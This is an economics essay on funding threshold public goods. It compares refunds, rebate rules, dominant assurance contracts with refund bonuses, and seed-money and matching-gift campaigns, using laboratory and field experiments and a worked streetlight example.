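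At each of the three lower rewards, the group with a refund succeeded more often than the groups without one. The theory fits the results better than one might expect, given that the players had no reason to solve equations. Without a refund, it predicts no success unless the reward exceeds about 38 tokens, and the groups' results improved sharply between 30 and 40. With a refund, it predicts too little success at the lowest reward and too much at 30. Each refund result comes from a single group, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

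The benefit of a refund also took time to appear. When the reward was 20 tokens, the two groups without a refund gave an average of 42 and 38 tokens in the first five rounds, slightly more than the refund group's 36. By the last five rounds, the refund group was giving 42, while the no-refund group that played all 25 rounds was giving 6. The first five rounds alone would have shown no gain from a refund, which is what Dawes and colleagues had found for a money-back guarantee.

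When players could contribute any amount, the refund mattered most for high targets. It made no significant difference when ten people had to raise 25 tokens. At a target of 50 it added about 24 tokens to the group's average contribution in the last five rounds, and at 75 it added about 60. Cadsby and Maynes attribute this to risk, since each player has to put more at stake to reach a higher target. Raising the target hurt groups without a refund but had no significant effect on groups with one, as one would expect if the refund removed the fear of losing money.

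Refunds may also encourage people to offer more than the good is worth to them, which Bagnoli and Lipman's argument rules out. Rondeau and colleagues followed their group of 50 with three groups of 45 students, each group facing a $45 target. One group knew both its size and the target, so its members could easily work out that $1 each would be enough. Only seven of them offered exactly $1. The average offer was $2.89, and the group pledged about $130 in all. Some students offered more than the good was worth to them. The researchers suggest that they may have mistaken the refund and the return of surplus money for a guarantee that they could not lose. Every group had both protections, so the experiment cannot show how much the refund contributed to the high offers.

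Cadsby and Maynes ran two refund groups with a target of 75 tokens and a reward of only 10 each. An equal share of the target was 7.5 tokens, so members had little to gain. One group with the same target and reward but no refund ended up giving about 2 tokens in total per round. The refund groups averaged 72 and 67 tokens per round over the whole session, but they reached 75 in only two and three of their 25 rounds, respectively. Their members kept trying to give a little less than their share. The refund kept the others from giving up in response, but it gave nobody a reason to cover the last few tokens when somebody else might.

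## Rebates when the target is passed

A group that wants to reach its target reliably has to aim above it. Suppose each of the ten households on the dark street has a 90% chance of pledging $100. The street then reaches its $800 target about 93% of the time, but in about four out of five of those successes, nine or ten households pledge, which is $100 or $200 too much. If the households could be certain of one another's pledges, they could pledge exactly $800.

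A household choosing between pledging $100 and $120 therefore has two cases to consider. If the pledges would otherwise fall just short of the target, the extra $20 gets the lights built. If they would pass the target anyway, the extra $20 isn't needed, and whether the household loses it depends on what the organiser does with the surplus. A refund protects the household only when the target is missed, while a rebate returns money collected beyond the target. Marks and Croson call the loss from giving one more dollar, once the good is being provided, the "marginal penalty".

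Bagnoli and Lipman suggested that a rebate should never return more than a dollar for an extra dollar given. Under that condition, the successful equilibria are the same as without a rebate, because the group hits the target exactly in each one and there is no surplus to return. A rebate can still change what people do when they are unsure how much others will give.

### One surplus, seven rules

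Suppose the households can pledge any amount. One pledges $150, one $140, two $120 each, four $100 each, one $70 and one nothing. The total is $1,000, which is $200 more than the target.

With no rebate, the organiser keeps the $200 or spends it on something the households don't care about, and a household that pledges an extra dollar pays the full dollar. Under a proportional rebate, each household gets back the same fraction of its pledge, here 20%. If the $150 household had pledged one dollar more, it would have paid about 68 cents more, and its neighbours would have received that 68 cents through larger rebates.

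The organiser could also spend the surplus on more of the good, which Marks and Croson call a utilization rebate. New York's Niagara Mohawk Power Company asked customers for a monthly fee to build a renewable energy project, and any surplus could go towards planting trees. If each dollar spent on trees is worth 15 cents to every household on the street, $200 of trees gives each household $30 of benefit, including the one that paid nothing. A household that gives an extra dollar gets 15 cents of benefit back, so its net cost is 85 cents, while the street as a whole gets $1.50 of benefit.

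Two other rules use a lottery. Under winner-takes-all, one household gets the whole $200. If each household's chance is proportional to its pledge, the $150 household has a 15% chance and an expected prize of $30, the same as its proportional rebate. The organiser could instead give equal chances to the nine households that pledged, or to all ten. Under a random full rebate, the organiser draws households one at a time and returns each pledge in full until the money runs out. If a $120 household comes first and a $100 household second, the second gets only $80 back. A youth hockey association in Minnesota does something similar by selling $20 calendars and entering each buyer in a raffle to win the $20 back.

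Li, Anderson and Swallow (2016), in *Uniform price mechanisms for threshold public goods provision with complete information*, borrowed two more rules from auctions. Under the uniform price, all payers pay the same amount. The organiser looks for the lowest price that raises exactly $800 when charged to every household that pledged at least that much. Here it is $100, and the other two households pay nothing. However, there may be no such price. If one of the households that pledged $100 had pledged $95 instead, the street would not have got its lights despite $995 in pledges, because only seven households would have offered $100 and only eight would have offered the $88.89 that nine payers need.

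A uniform price cap avoids this. Each household pays its pledge or the cap, whichever is lower, and the organiser sets the cap so that the payments add up to $800. On the street, the household that pledged $70 pays in full and eight others pay $91.25 each.

Gerstmeier, Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023), in *Rebate Rules in Reward-Based Crowdfunding*, applied essentially the same arithmetic to projects whose backers receive a product if they pledge at least an entry fee. They call the result the bid cap, and with an entry fee of $50 it would again be $91.25 for these pledges.

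| Pledge | Pays with no rebate | Pays with proportional rebate | Pays with uniform price | Pays with price cap or bid cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $150 | $120 | $100 | $91.25 |
| $140 | $140 | $112 | $100 | $91.25 |
| $120 (two households) | $120 | $96 | $100 | $91.25 |
| $100 (four households) | $100 | $80 | $100 | $91.25 |
| $70 | $70 | $56 | $0 | $70 |
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total collected | $1,000 | $800 | $800 | $800 |

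Once pledges pass the target, a household above the cap can raise its pledge without paying more. A household below the cap pays the full amount of every extra dollar it pledges, as it would with no rebate. A proportional rebate gives every household a little protection by returning part of each extra dollar.

### Do rebates help groups reach the target?

Marks and Croson tested twelve groups of five people. Four groups had no rebate, four had a proportional rebate and four had a utilization rebate. Under the utilization rebate, each token given beyond the target of 125 brought every member 0.4 tokens, so the giver lost only 0.6 tokens.

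| | No rebate | Proportional rebate | Surplus buys more of the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average group contribution | 124.5 | 124.9 | 138.2 |
| Rounds that reached the target | 63% | 59% | 69% |
| Rounds that hit it exactly | 34% | 7% | 3% |
| Choices of exactly an equal share (25 tokens) | 51% | 28% | 7% |

Groups gave significantly more when the surplus bought more of the good, but their success rates did not differ significantly. Their giving also varied much more. After seeing the results, Marks and Croson suggested that some players were tempted to give a lot because extra tokens cost them little, and that others then cut back in later rounds. With no rebate, overshooting the target was costly, and players settled on equal shares far more often.

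These results suggest that a cash rebate does little, but later experiments contradict them. *Private Provision of Public Goods* (Li 2015) describes one with 60 players and a target of 30. In one version, players were in groups of five and all valued the good at 10. In the other, they were in groups of ten and their values ran from 4 to 12. Everyone knew these values, but the experimenters reshuffled the groups or the values after every round, so players could not settle into a pattern as those in Marks and Croson's experiment could.

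Gerstmeier and colleagues went further and gave players no feedback. Groups of ten backers had to raise 300 units, with an entry fee of 15. They played one round in which the project was worth a known 45 to each backer, then ten more with random values between 30 and 60. With no rebate, any surplus went to an eleventh player who represented the project's creator.

| How often groups reached the target | No rebate | Proportional rebate | Price cap or bid cap |
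|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Croson | 63% | 59% | Not tested |
| Li, equal values | 46% | 60% | 59% |
| Li, unequal values | 58% | 65% | 71% |
| Gerstmeier and colleagues, single round | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Gerstmeier and colleagues, ten rounds | 35% | 88% | 85% |

The single-round figures come from only four groups per rule, so 25% means one group. Still, the only experiment in the table with no gain from a rebate kept the same five people together, with known values and a report of the total after each round. Li points to this kind of difference, as do Gerstmeier and colleagues. Players who can learn each other's habits need less protection against giving too much. Li also cites a 2005 experiment by Gailmard and Palfrey, in which a proportional rebate raised contributions significantly when values were private. With private values, a rebate matters even in equilibrium, because a group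 that happens to have many members who value the good highly will exceed the target even if nobody makes a mistake.

It is less clear which cash rebate is best. In Li's experiment, the bid cap did significantly better than no rebate in both versions, while the proportional rebate did so only when values were equal. However, the two rebates' success rates were statistically indistinguishable. The cap also did better in a second experiment with private values. Liu, Swallow and Anderson (2011), in *Assessing a Provision Game for Two Units of a Public Good*, instead expected people to give more under the proportional rebate than under the cap, and their tests were consistent with this. In Gerstmeier and colleagues' experiment, the two rules performed about equally, but payments were more even under the cap, and more backers pledged above their own value under the proportional rebate. The researchers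 suspect that some of these backers were gambling on a large rebate, although pledging above their value could not raise their earnings and might have left them with a loss.

The uniform price without the cap attracted by far the highest pledges in Li's experiment, averaging 36 and 44 against a target of 30. But groups succeeded only 43% and 40% of the time, because there was often no single price that would have raised the target given their pledges.

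### Pledges as a measure of value

A fundraiser cares about reaching the target, but an economist advising a government may care more about what people would truly pay, since that shows whether the good is worth its cost. A rebate rule that serves one purpose well can serve the other badly.

Spencer, Swallow and colleagues (2008), in *Rebate Rules in Threshold Public Good Provision*, compared six rebate rules. They split 270 students into six groups of 45, one for each rule, and each student decided once how much to contribute. Everyone had $6 and a private value for the good of between $1.50 and $4.50, and these values added up to $135 in each group. The students knew their group's size but not its target, which was between $41 and $48. They got their contributions back if the group missed its target.

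Every group easily passed the target, with pledges of $121 to $188, so the experiment could not show which rule was most likely to reach it. The rules did differ in how well pledges reflected the good's value to students. The last column below gives the estimated increase in a student's pledge when the good was worth one dollar more to them.

| Rebate rule | Pledges as a share of total value | Extra pledge per extra $1 of value |
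|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 99% | $0.77 |
| Winner-takes-all, chances proportional to pledges | 139% | $0.50 |
| Winner-takes-all, equal chances for contributors | 132% | $0.84 |
| Winner-takes-all, equal chances for everyone | 90% | −$0.01 |
| Random full rebate, equal chances | 108% | −$0.07 |
| Random full rebate, chances proportional to pledges | 133% | −$0.15 |

The proportional rebate and the winner-takes-all lottery with proportional chances have the same expected payoff, yet the lottery raised 41% more money. Students seem to have paid for the chance of a prize as well as for the good. When non-contributors could also win, the lottery did not raise this extra money.

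Total pledges can be close to 100% of total value even when individuals don't pledge what the good is worth to them. If students had tossed a coin to decide between pledging nothing and pledging all $6, they would have averaged $3, the same as the average value, but their pledges would have been unrelated to their own values. Something like this seems to have happened under the fourth and fifth rules in the table, where pledges had almost no relation to value. Only the proportional rebate produced estimates consistent with each student pledging roughly what the good was worth to them. Its practical drawback is that the rebates can be very small. If 400 people exceed the target by $40 in total, the organiser must send them an average of ten cents each.

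The lotteries look attractive to a fundraiser, but they can also lead groups to fund goods that cost more than they are worth. The group that pledged $188 would have funded a good that cost $160 and was worth $135 to its members, leaving them $25 worse off in total.

The proportional rebate may not measure value well in small groups. In Rondeau and colleagues' experiments with this rebate, only the large groups pledged close to their full value. Gerstmeier and colleagues' backers, in groups of ten, pledged 82% of their value in the repeated rounds. Gerstmeier and colleagues suggest that their result differed from Spencer and colleagues' because they announced the target, whereas Spencer and colleagues hid it. Group size seems a likelier explanation. According to Li, Rondeau and colleagues found that group size significantly affected pledges, while information about the group's size and the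 target did not. Every group under Spencer and colleagues' lottery rules had 45 members, so those results may not carry over to groups of ten.

Li recommends the uniform price for measuring value and the price cap for getting the good provided. Even under the uniform price, groups pledged only part of what the good was worth to them. In the version with unequal values, they pledged about 64% of that value, compared with 47% under the cap.

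Another approach is to use a strategy-proof rule, under which people do best by bidding honestly whatever others do. *Comparing Crowdfunding Mechanisms* tested such a rule for reward-based crowdfunding. In theory, it beats the all-or-nothing model on both profit and funding success. In the laboratory, a version in which people bid over time did better than one with sealed bids, so how people pledge matters even when they have an incentive to be honest.

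### What a fair rebate can do

Rouault and Zoroglu (2025), in *Designing Rebate Rules in Public Goods Provision*, ask which rules satisfy the properties a rebate ought to have. One is that people who give the same amount get the same rebate. Another is that if someone already giving at least the average cost gives more, they get all of the extra back unless it pays for a bigger project.

No rebate rule can have both properties. Suppose three neighbours pledge $60, $40 and $20 towards a gate costing $120, so there is no surplus. If the second neighbour raises their pledge to $60, the surplus is $20, and the second property requires that all of it go back to them. But the first neighbour has also pledged $60, so the first property requires that they receive $20 too, and the surplus is too small to pay both.

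Organisers might also want to promise that nobody who is due a rebate will lose it entirely because more people join. Rouault and Zoroglu prove that the only rule that keeps this promise and treats equal givers equally returns nothing to anyone. New contributors can bring in enough money for a more expensive version of the project, which may use up the whole surplus.

They then weaken the requirements and arrive at a rule that gives rebates only to people who pledged more than the average cost, in proportion to the excess. On the street, the average cost is $80 and the excess pledges total $290, so the $200 surplus returns about 69 cents of each excess dollar. The $150 household pays about $102, the $100 households about $86 and the $70 household its full $70. An extra dollar from the $150 household would cost it about 24 cents, compared with 68 cents under the proportional rebate. Under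 the price cap, that dollar would cost the household nothing, but a household pledging between the $80 average and the cap would get none of an extra dollar back.

Rouault and Zoroglu take the pledges as given, so their proofs do not show that people would pledge more under this rule. They leave that question to experiments.

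## Dominant assurance contracts

A refund removes the risk of pledging, but a household that expects the scheme to fail still has nothing to gain by pledging. Tabarrok proposed that the organiser also pay a bonus to everyone who pledged, but only if the pledges miss the target. An assurance contract with this refund bonus is called a dominant assurance contract because, in its simplest version, pledging is a dominant strategy.

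### Tabarrok's contract

In Tabarrok's model, an entrepreneur offers the same contract to N people, each of whom values the good at V. The contract sets a bonus F, a price S and a required number of signatures K. Each person accepts or rejects it independently. If fewer than K people accept, the entrepreneur pays F to each person who accepted. If K or more accept, each of them pays S, and the entrepreneur spends C to provide the good. People who rejected the contract can enjoy the good too.

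Suppose an entrepreneur offers the street's ten households a contract that needs all ten signatures, with a price of $80 and a bonus of $20.

| | At least one other household refuses | All nine others sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | +$20 | +$70 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Signing is better in both columns, so it is strictly dominant, whereas a refund alone made it only weakly dominant. A household that expects a neighbour to refuse will still sign to get the $20. If all ten reason this way, the lights go up and the entrepreneur pays no bonus. The bonus can therefore be very small, as long as it is worth more than the trouble of signing.

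A promised payment can change what people do even if nobody ends up receiving it. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, where a promise to repay depositors prevents the bank run that would have made repayment necessary. People must believe the contract's promise, so he assumes that a court would enforce it.

The entrepreneur can charge much more than $80. At $149, each household still gains $1 by signing if all the others sign, and the entrepreneur collects $1,490 for lights that cost $800. The $690 profit is nearly the whole $700 net value of the lights, so an entrepreneur has a reason to provide the good exactly when it is worth more than it costs. But the households gain almost nothing. Tabarrok argued that because offering a contract costs little, rival entrepreneurs would undercut one another until the price fell to $80.

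Another drawback of a high price is that it gives households a reason to collude, which the model leaves out because its households do not negotiate. At $149, each household gains $1 if the lights go up and $20 if they don't. Nine households could sign, pay the tenth to refuse, and share $180 in bonuses. At $80, each of them would give up a $70 gain by doing this.

### When eight signatures are enough

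An organiser who fears that one neighbour will refuse to sign will not want to require all ten signatures. If the project needs eight pledges of $100 and the bonus is $20, a household faces these gains and losses.

| | 0 to 6 others pledge | Exactly 7 others pledge | 8 or 9 others pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | +$20 | +$50 | +$50 |
| Do not pledge | $0 | $0 | +$150 |

Pledging is no longer dominant, because a household that expects eight others to pledge does better by staying out. (If the good were excludable, like a bridge with a gate, the entrepreneur could shut out the people who hadn't signed. The $150 would then become zero, and signing would be dominant whatever number the contract required.)

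The bonus removes all 848 equilibria in which the street stays dark under a plain refund. A household that hasn't pledged now gains $20 by joining if six or fewer others have pledged, and $50 if seven have. Only the 45 equilibria with exactly eight pledges remain. A household that is sure the project will fail wants to sign and collect the bonus, so pessimism can't keep the street dark in the same way.

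The households still have no way of deciding which eight should pay, so a symmetric mixed equilibrium survives too. The bonus changes the condition for it:

$20 × P(6 or fewer) + $50 × P(exactly 7) = $100 × P(8 or 9)

Each P is the probability that the given number of the other nine households pledge. Each household then pledges with probability of about 0.72, and the lights go up about 44% of the time, compared with 22% under a plain refund. A household's average gain rises from about $14 to $36.

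The organiser pays for part of that gain, spending an average of about $69 per campaign on bonuses and keeping about $22 from pledges beyond the eighth. Raising the bonus to $50 would bring the chance of success to 57% but double the average spent on bonuses to about $138. Tabarrok sets this mixed equilibrium aside in a note because it never occurs in his full model, where a profit-seeking entrepreneur requires everybody to sign.

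### Bonuses in proportion to the pledge

*The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) adapts the idea to campaigns in which people choose how much to give, by making the bonus a fixed percentage of each person's pledge. Suppose the bonus is 20% and the street has pledged $700 toward its $800 target. Any household could increase its bonus by pledging a few dollars more, so $700 is not a stable total. This competition for bonuses pushes pledges up to the target.

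The bonus also rules out the most lopsided ways of sharing the cost. A household that pledges $130 when the total is exactly $800 gains $20 from the lights. If it withheld one dollar, the project would fail and it would collect 20% of $129, or almost $26. No household will therefore pay more than $125 in a successful equilibrium. A higher bonus lowers this ceiling. At 87.5% the ceiling is $80, so the ten households can raise $800 only if each pledges $80, but the organiser must be ready to pay out nearly $700 if the project fails.

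### Values that only the household knows

So far, the entrepreneur has known what the lights are worth to each household. If each household instead knows only its own value, anywhere from $0 to $300, a $20 bonus lowers the cut-off for pledging $100 from about $135 to about $102. The chance of getting the eight pledges rises from 10% to 28%, and the entrepreneur pays about $84 in bonuses on average.

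Tabarrok worked out what an entrepreneur could earn under this kind of uncertainty. If V* is the cut-off value above which people sign, then:

Expected profit = V* × K × P(exactly K people sign) − C × P(K or more sign)

The bonus and the price do not appear separately in the formula because they matter only through the cut-off they produce. The formula depends on the chance of exactly K signatures because every signer is pivotal in that case. Each must pay to get the good, as with a private good, so nobody can free-ride.

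In Tabarrok's example, the good costs nothing to provide and people's values for it are spread evenly from zero to some maximum. The entrepreneur does best by requiring about half the people to sign, and the contract succeeds about half the time. Tabarrok wrote that expected profit would then be proportional to N/2, where N is the number of people, which would make the contract as useful for a city as for a street. Later readers have disputed this, and the formula supports them. The required number of signers, K, grows in proportion to N, but the chance that exactly half the people sign shrinks roughly as one over the square root of N, so expected profit grows only with the square root of N.

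The difference is enormous for large groups. The table uses the street's values of $0 to $300 and the entrepreneur's best choice of terms.

| Households | Average total value of the lights | Most the entrepreneur can expect to collect, after bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,500 | $190 |
| 100 | $15,000 | $600 |
| 10,000 | $1.5 million | $6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $150 million | $60,000 |

These figures depend on some people placing almost no value on the good. If the entrepreneur knew that every household valued the lights at $100 or more, a contract requiring all the signatures at $99 would bring in $99 per household, however large the group. But it is hard to find a large group in which everyone certainly values the good that much. It also helps if values cluster around the average. In another of Tabarrok's examples, with 100 people, the entrepreneur does best by requiring all 100 signatures,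 and the cut-off is about half the average value.

A sponsor who doesn't need a profit can raise the chance of success by offering a larger bonus. In *Assurance Contracts in Threshold Public Goods Provision with Incomplete Information*, An, Li and Liu (2017) studied contracts that succeed only if everyone signs, again with values spread evenly from zero. In a large group, the chance of success approaches the bonus divided by the sum of the bonus and the price. If a hundred households must each pay $80 and the bonus is also $80, the lights are installed about half the time.

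The cut-off in this example is only about $2, so households that hardly care about the lights sign for an even chance of an $80 bonus. The sponsor collects $8,000 when the project succeeds and pays out nearly as much when it fails. These amounts cancel out on average, so the sponsor bears the cost of the lights alone. In simulations, An and colleagues found that a sponsor who gets no benefit from the good always expects a loss, which grows with the size of the group. The contract makes more sense for a sponsor who wants the good, such as a company that would profit later from the project.

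### Bonuses in the laboratory

Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, ran the first experiment, using proportional bonuses and simultaneous pledges. People responded to the bonuses in the predicted direction, but with systematic deviations that fitted a model in which people choose better options more often than worse ones without always choosing the best. Other researchers read the results as showing that bonuses improved on a plain refund only in some settings and periods.

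A second experiment by the same pair, published in 2019, let people pledge repeatedly while watching the total rise, as on a crowdfunding site. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, reused some of its sessions and added new ones, for 280 students in total. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project, and two projects were always open at once. Each member's private value for a project was between 20 and 100. Some projects offered only a refund. Others added a 20% refund bonus, either on all pledges or only on those made in the first minute.

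| | No bonus | 20% bonus at any time | 20% bonus in first minute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that reached the target | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall when a project failed | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonuses per project | 0 | 21 | 13 |
| Fundraiser's average return if the project costs 273 | 15 | 3 | 16 |
| Fundraiser's average return if the project costs 250 | 25 | 17 | 32 |

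Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly, with no significant difference between them. The smaller shortfalls fit the theory that bonuses remove the outcomes in which hardly anybody gives. In projects that failed, 22% of people gave nothing under the plain refund, compared with 8% with a bonus.

When the bonus ran for the full two minutes, people held back and then rushed to pledge at the end, and many campaigns failed as a result. In 94% of these campaigns, the group reached a point where one person could profitably have covered the remaining gap, but in the median case only ten seconds were left. Paying the bonus only for early pledges brought this point forward to about the halfway mark and cost less, because fewer pledges qualified.

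The last two rows of the table concern how the fundraiser pays for the bonuses. The fundraiser collects at least 300 for a project that costs less, and uses the margin to cover bonuses on projects that fail. On a project that costs 273, the fundraiser earned 16 with the early bonus instead of 15, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimates. The case for bonuses is more convincing when the margin is larger. But every project in the experiment was worth at least 469 to its group, so the results do not show what happens when a fundraiser offers bonuses on a project that people don't want enough.

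The size of the bonus also mattered. When Cason and colleagues offered a fixed bonus of 6 to anyone who gave at least 30, 63% of projects succeeded, compared with 50% for a bonus of 3. Halving the early bonus to 10% lowered the success rate to 49%, not much above the rate with no bonus.

Liu, Li and Swallow (2020), in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*, tested fixed bonuses on goods that come in several units. Groups of five to seven students offered money for up to six units, each worth less to them than the one before. Each unit cost 10 per member. If a group failed to fund a unit, anyone who had offered at least the bonus amount for it received the bonus. With a bonus of 14 on each of the first three units, groups funded them 95%, 77% and 45% of the time, compared with 80%, 53% and 13% without a bonus.

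A bonus of 10 did not significantly help with the first two units, probably because it encouraged people to limit their offers. Someone who values a unit at 18 and offers 12 gains 6 if the group funds it. If that person cuts the offer to 10 and the unit fails as a result, they get the bonus of 10 instead. The bonus may also have worked as a focal point, since 47% of offers were exactly 10 when the bonus was 10, compared with 17% without a bonus.

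The provider of the good did worse with a bonus than without one, and made a loss under four of the five bonus schemes, all except the bonus of 14 on the first three units. The participants' gains more than made up for this, so total gains were higher under every scheme than without a bonus.

Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes the newest experiment, which applies the contract to holdouts, such as landowners who refuse to sell to a developer who needs several neighbouring plots. In each round, owners decided whether to accept an offer for their asset. The sale went ahead only if enough owners accepted, and those who held out could earn more than those who sold. Owners who accepted received a bonus if the sale fell through. In the second half of the sessions, the bonus raised the number of sales by 35%, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often.

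### Campaigns with real donors

Liu and colleagues also tested the contract by mail. In April and May 2014 they sent 2,000 letters to households in Jamestown and on Aquidneck Island, Rhode Island, asking for money to pay a farmer to delay mowing a ten-acre hayfield so that bobolinks, a grassland bird, could nest there. Every letter promised a refund if the campaign fell short. Some also promised a bonus of $20 or $40 to anyone who pledged at least a stated minimum. About a quarter of the letters never arrived, and 66 people gave a total of $4,377. Neither the minimum nor the bonus significantly changed how many people took part, but with so few donors the test could easily have missed a real effect.

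Some residents told the researchers they found the offer puzzling because charities do not normally pay donors when a project falls through. Liu and colleagues suggested presenting the bonus as a patron's thanks for trying, similar to a challenge grant, in which a large donor promises money if others give too. The patron could be a charity, a government agency or a wealthy supporter who wants the project to happen.

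A few people have run small campaigns of their own. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* (2023) lists the four that its author knew of, of which one clearly succeeded:

- The Center for Election Science raised $300 from 20 people, and the last three pledges came in the final half hour.
- A writer offered to review a book if ten people each sent $20, and got nine.
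- Manifold, a website for betting on future events, tried to raise 2,500 units of its play money to add a dark mode. It fell short, but the developers built the feature anyway.
- An appeal for $700 to fund house dinners in Berkeley failed. Its payment links did not work for the first few days, and commenters called it a scam and asked whether it was legal.

The essay was an appeal of this kind for $629 to pay for a month's work on a website for such contracts, and it raised nearly three times that amount. Most of the money arrived after Tabarrok publicised the appeal on his blog. Some donors gave after it had reached its target, when they could neither earn a bonus nor affect the outcome. Goodwill towards the idea probably explains this result better than the incentives do. The site opened in November 2023 as EnsureDone, with three projects.

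The book review is an example of a contract that failed. Panickssery promised to send back $25 for every $20 if fewer than ten people paid. Nine people paid, so each made $5 and he lost $45. He suspected that some of them paid for the novelty or because they expected the campaign to fail.

Such gamblers are a risk for any organiser. On the street, with a price of $100 and a bonus of $20, anyone who pledges but values the lights at less than $120 is better off if the project fails, and so has a motive to talk the neighbours out of signing. But each gambler's pledge counts towards the target, so if enough people bet on failure, the project succeeds and they have to pay. The safest bet is to pledge at the last minute, when the project is clearly going to fall far short. Paying bonuses only on early pledges removes that option, which is another argument for the design that Cason and colleagues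 tested.

The greater danger for an honest organiser is setting the wrong price. Suppose the organiser asks for eight pledges of $160 for lights that each household values at only $150. Nobody wants to be the eighth to sign, so in every equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random, seven households sign, the street stays dark and the organiser owes $140. The same mistake in an ordinary crowdfunding campaign would cost the organiser little. Tabarrok pointed out that a failed offer shows who values the good most, because those are the people who signed, and that the organiser could use this information in a second offer. He left open how people would behave in the first round if they expected a second.

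The essay suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on whether a campaign will succeed, could help organisers set the price. The markets had given the book review a 90% chance of success, the dinners 45% and the dark mode 10%. The book review fell one pledge short, but three campaigns are far too few to judge the markets by.

The organiser's risk can also help donors judge a project. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more likely to offer a bonus, because their projects are less likely to fail and the bonus is therefore cheaper to promise. Donors can then take the offer as a sign of quality, and an experiment supported this. The signal works only if donors trust the organiser to pay, and the plan for the 2023 website was for organisers to put up the bonus money as collateral.

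## What fundraising campaigns show

An organiser who wants to light the dark street could raise part of the $800 privately before asking the neighbours, which fundraisers call seed money. With $700 already raised, any household would gain by paying the last $100 itself, because the lights are worth $150 to it. The equilibrium in which nobody pays would therefore disappear. The economist James Andreoni built a theory of fundraising on this argument in 1998. In theory, seed money and refunds are two ways to avoid the outcome in which nobody pays. Researchers have tested both by writing to real donors.

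### Seed money and refunds by post

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida in late 1999 to raise money for a new environmental policy centre at a university. Every household had an income above $70,000 and had given to charity before. They split the households at random into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a separate $3,000 computer. The centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price, depending on the group. If a group fell short, the centre would either refund its donations (three groups) or spend them on other running costs (the other three).

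| Seed money | Still needed | Refund | Households that gave | Average gift | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | No | 3.4% | $11.88 | $202 |
| 10% | $2,700 | Yes | 4.0% | $18.95 | $379 |
| 33% | $2,000 | No | 6.6% | $24.39 | $805 |
| 33% | $2,000 | Yes | 6.2% | $27.84 | $863 |
| 67% | $1,000 | No | 8.4% | $35.36 | $1,485 |
| 67% | $1,000 | Yes | 8.0% | $44.38 | $1,775 |

Seed money increased giving far more than refunds did. Raising it from 10% to 67% of the goal more than doubled the share of households that gave, and the average gift rose from about $15 to about $40. The two groups with the most seed money gave $3,260 in total, compared with $581 from the two with the least. Refunds raised total giving by only 21%. They had no measurable effect on how many households gave, and their effect on the size of gifts was statistically significant only when the researchers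 combined all three levels of seed money.

Offering refunds didn't change whether any computer was bought. Both groups with 67% seed money reached their target, and the other four each fell more than $1,100 short. Refunds were expensive for the centre, which had to return $1,242 to the two refund groups that failed. It kept $1,775 from the three refund groups and $2,492 from the other three. Seed money is also a cost if the organiser has to find it, and each extra $1,700 of it brought in only about $1,340 more in gifts.

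Andreoni's theory explains why seed money might help, but two of its predictions did not match the results. It predicts that giving will jump from nothing to the full target once there is enough seed money, but giving rose steadily. It also predicts that seed money will matter less when donors are offered a refund, but seed money raised giving by about the same amount with or without one. List and Lucking-Reiley thought it more promising to treat seed money as a sign of quality. A household that knows nothing about a new research centre may be reassured to learn that somebody has already put up $2,000.

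A larger trial in Australia supports the result on seed money more clearly than the one on refunds. Donazzan, Erkal and Koh, in *Impact of Rebates and Refunds on Contributions to Threshold Public Goods*, wrote to 24,000 households in 2009 on behalf of Life Goes On, a small charity that ran a telephone counselling service. Each of twelve groups had to fund a $2,000 training module, and half started with $1,000 of seed money. Only 150 households gave, and no group reached its target. Among households offered neither a refund nor a rebate, 0.83% gave with seed money and 0.28% without it. A refund alone had no significant effect on how many people gave or how much they gave.

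Adding a proportional rebate to the refund seemed to help, but only where there was no seed money. The average gift rose to $88, from about $30 with neither a refund nor a rebate. However, five people gave $1,550 of the $1,850 total, and the other 16 donors averaged about $19. Donazzan and colleagues argue that the large gifts were not flukes, since they made up almost a quarter of the gifts under that rule and nobody gave more than $100 under any other rule. This is reasonable, but a finding that depends on five donors needs repeating. They suggest that an unknown charity can show it is reliable by offering to return money, and that seed money makes this reassurance less necessary.

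### Challenge gifts and matching gifts

A large donor can support a campaign with a challenge gift or a matching gift. A challenge gift is a form of seed money, which the donor commits whatever others do. The size of a matching gift depends on what others give, for instance a dollar for each dollar they give, up to a limit. Rondeau and List (2008, *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*) compared the two with 3,000 British Columbia supporters of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. The club wanted to bring its education programme to 200 more children. It wrote to four groups of 750, and every letter included a money-back guarantee.

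The guarantee made the two kinds of gift equivalent. In both cases supporters had to give $2,500 to reach the $5,000 target. If they succeeded, the large donor's $2,500 would pay for the rest, and if they failed, they would get their money back. A match normally makes each donation go further, but here a dollar had the same effect under either offer, so any difference in giving would come from how supporters understood the offer.

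The last column of the table comes from a laboratory version. Students in groups of six had $12 each, and each group needed to raise either $45 or $22.50 for a fund that would pay every member $9.

| Offer | Donors | Average gift | Total given | Average given in laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full target, no large gift | 30 | $45.83 | $1,375 | $7.53 |
| Full target, half already given | 37 | $43.78 | $1,620 | $6.84 |
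| Full target, first half matched | 36 | $34.31 | $1,235 | $5.76 |
| Half the target, no large gift mentioned | 34 | $27.79 | $945 | $7.33 |

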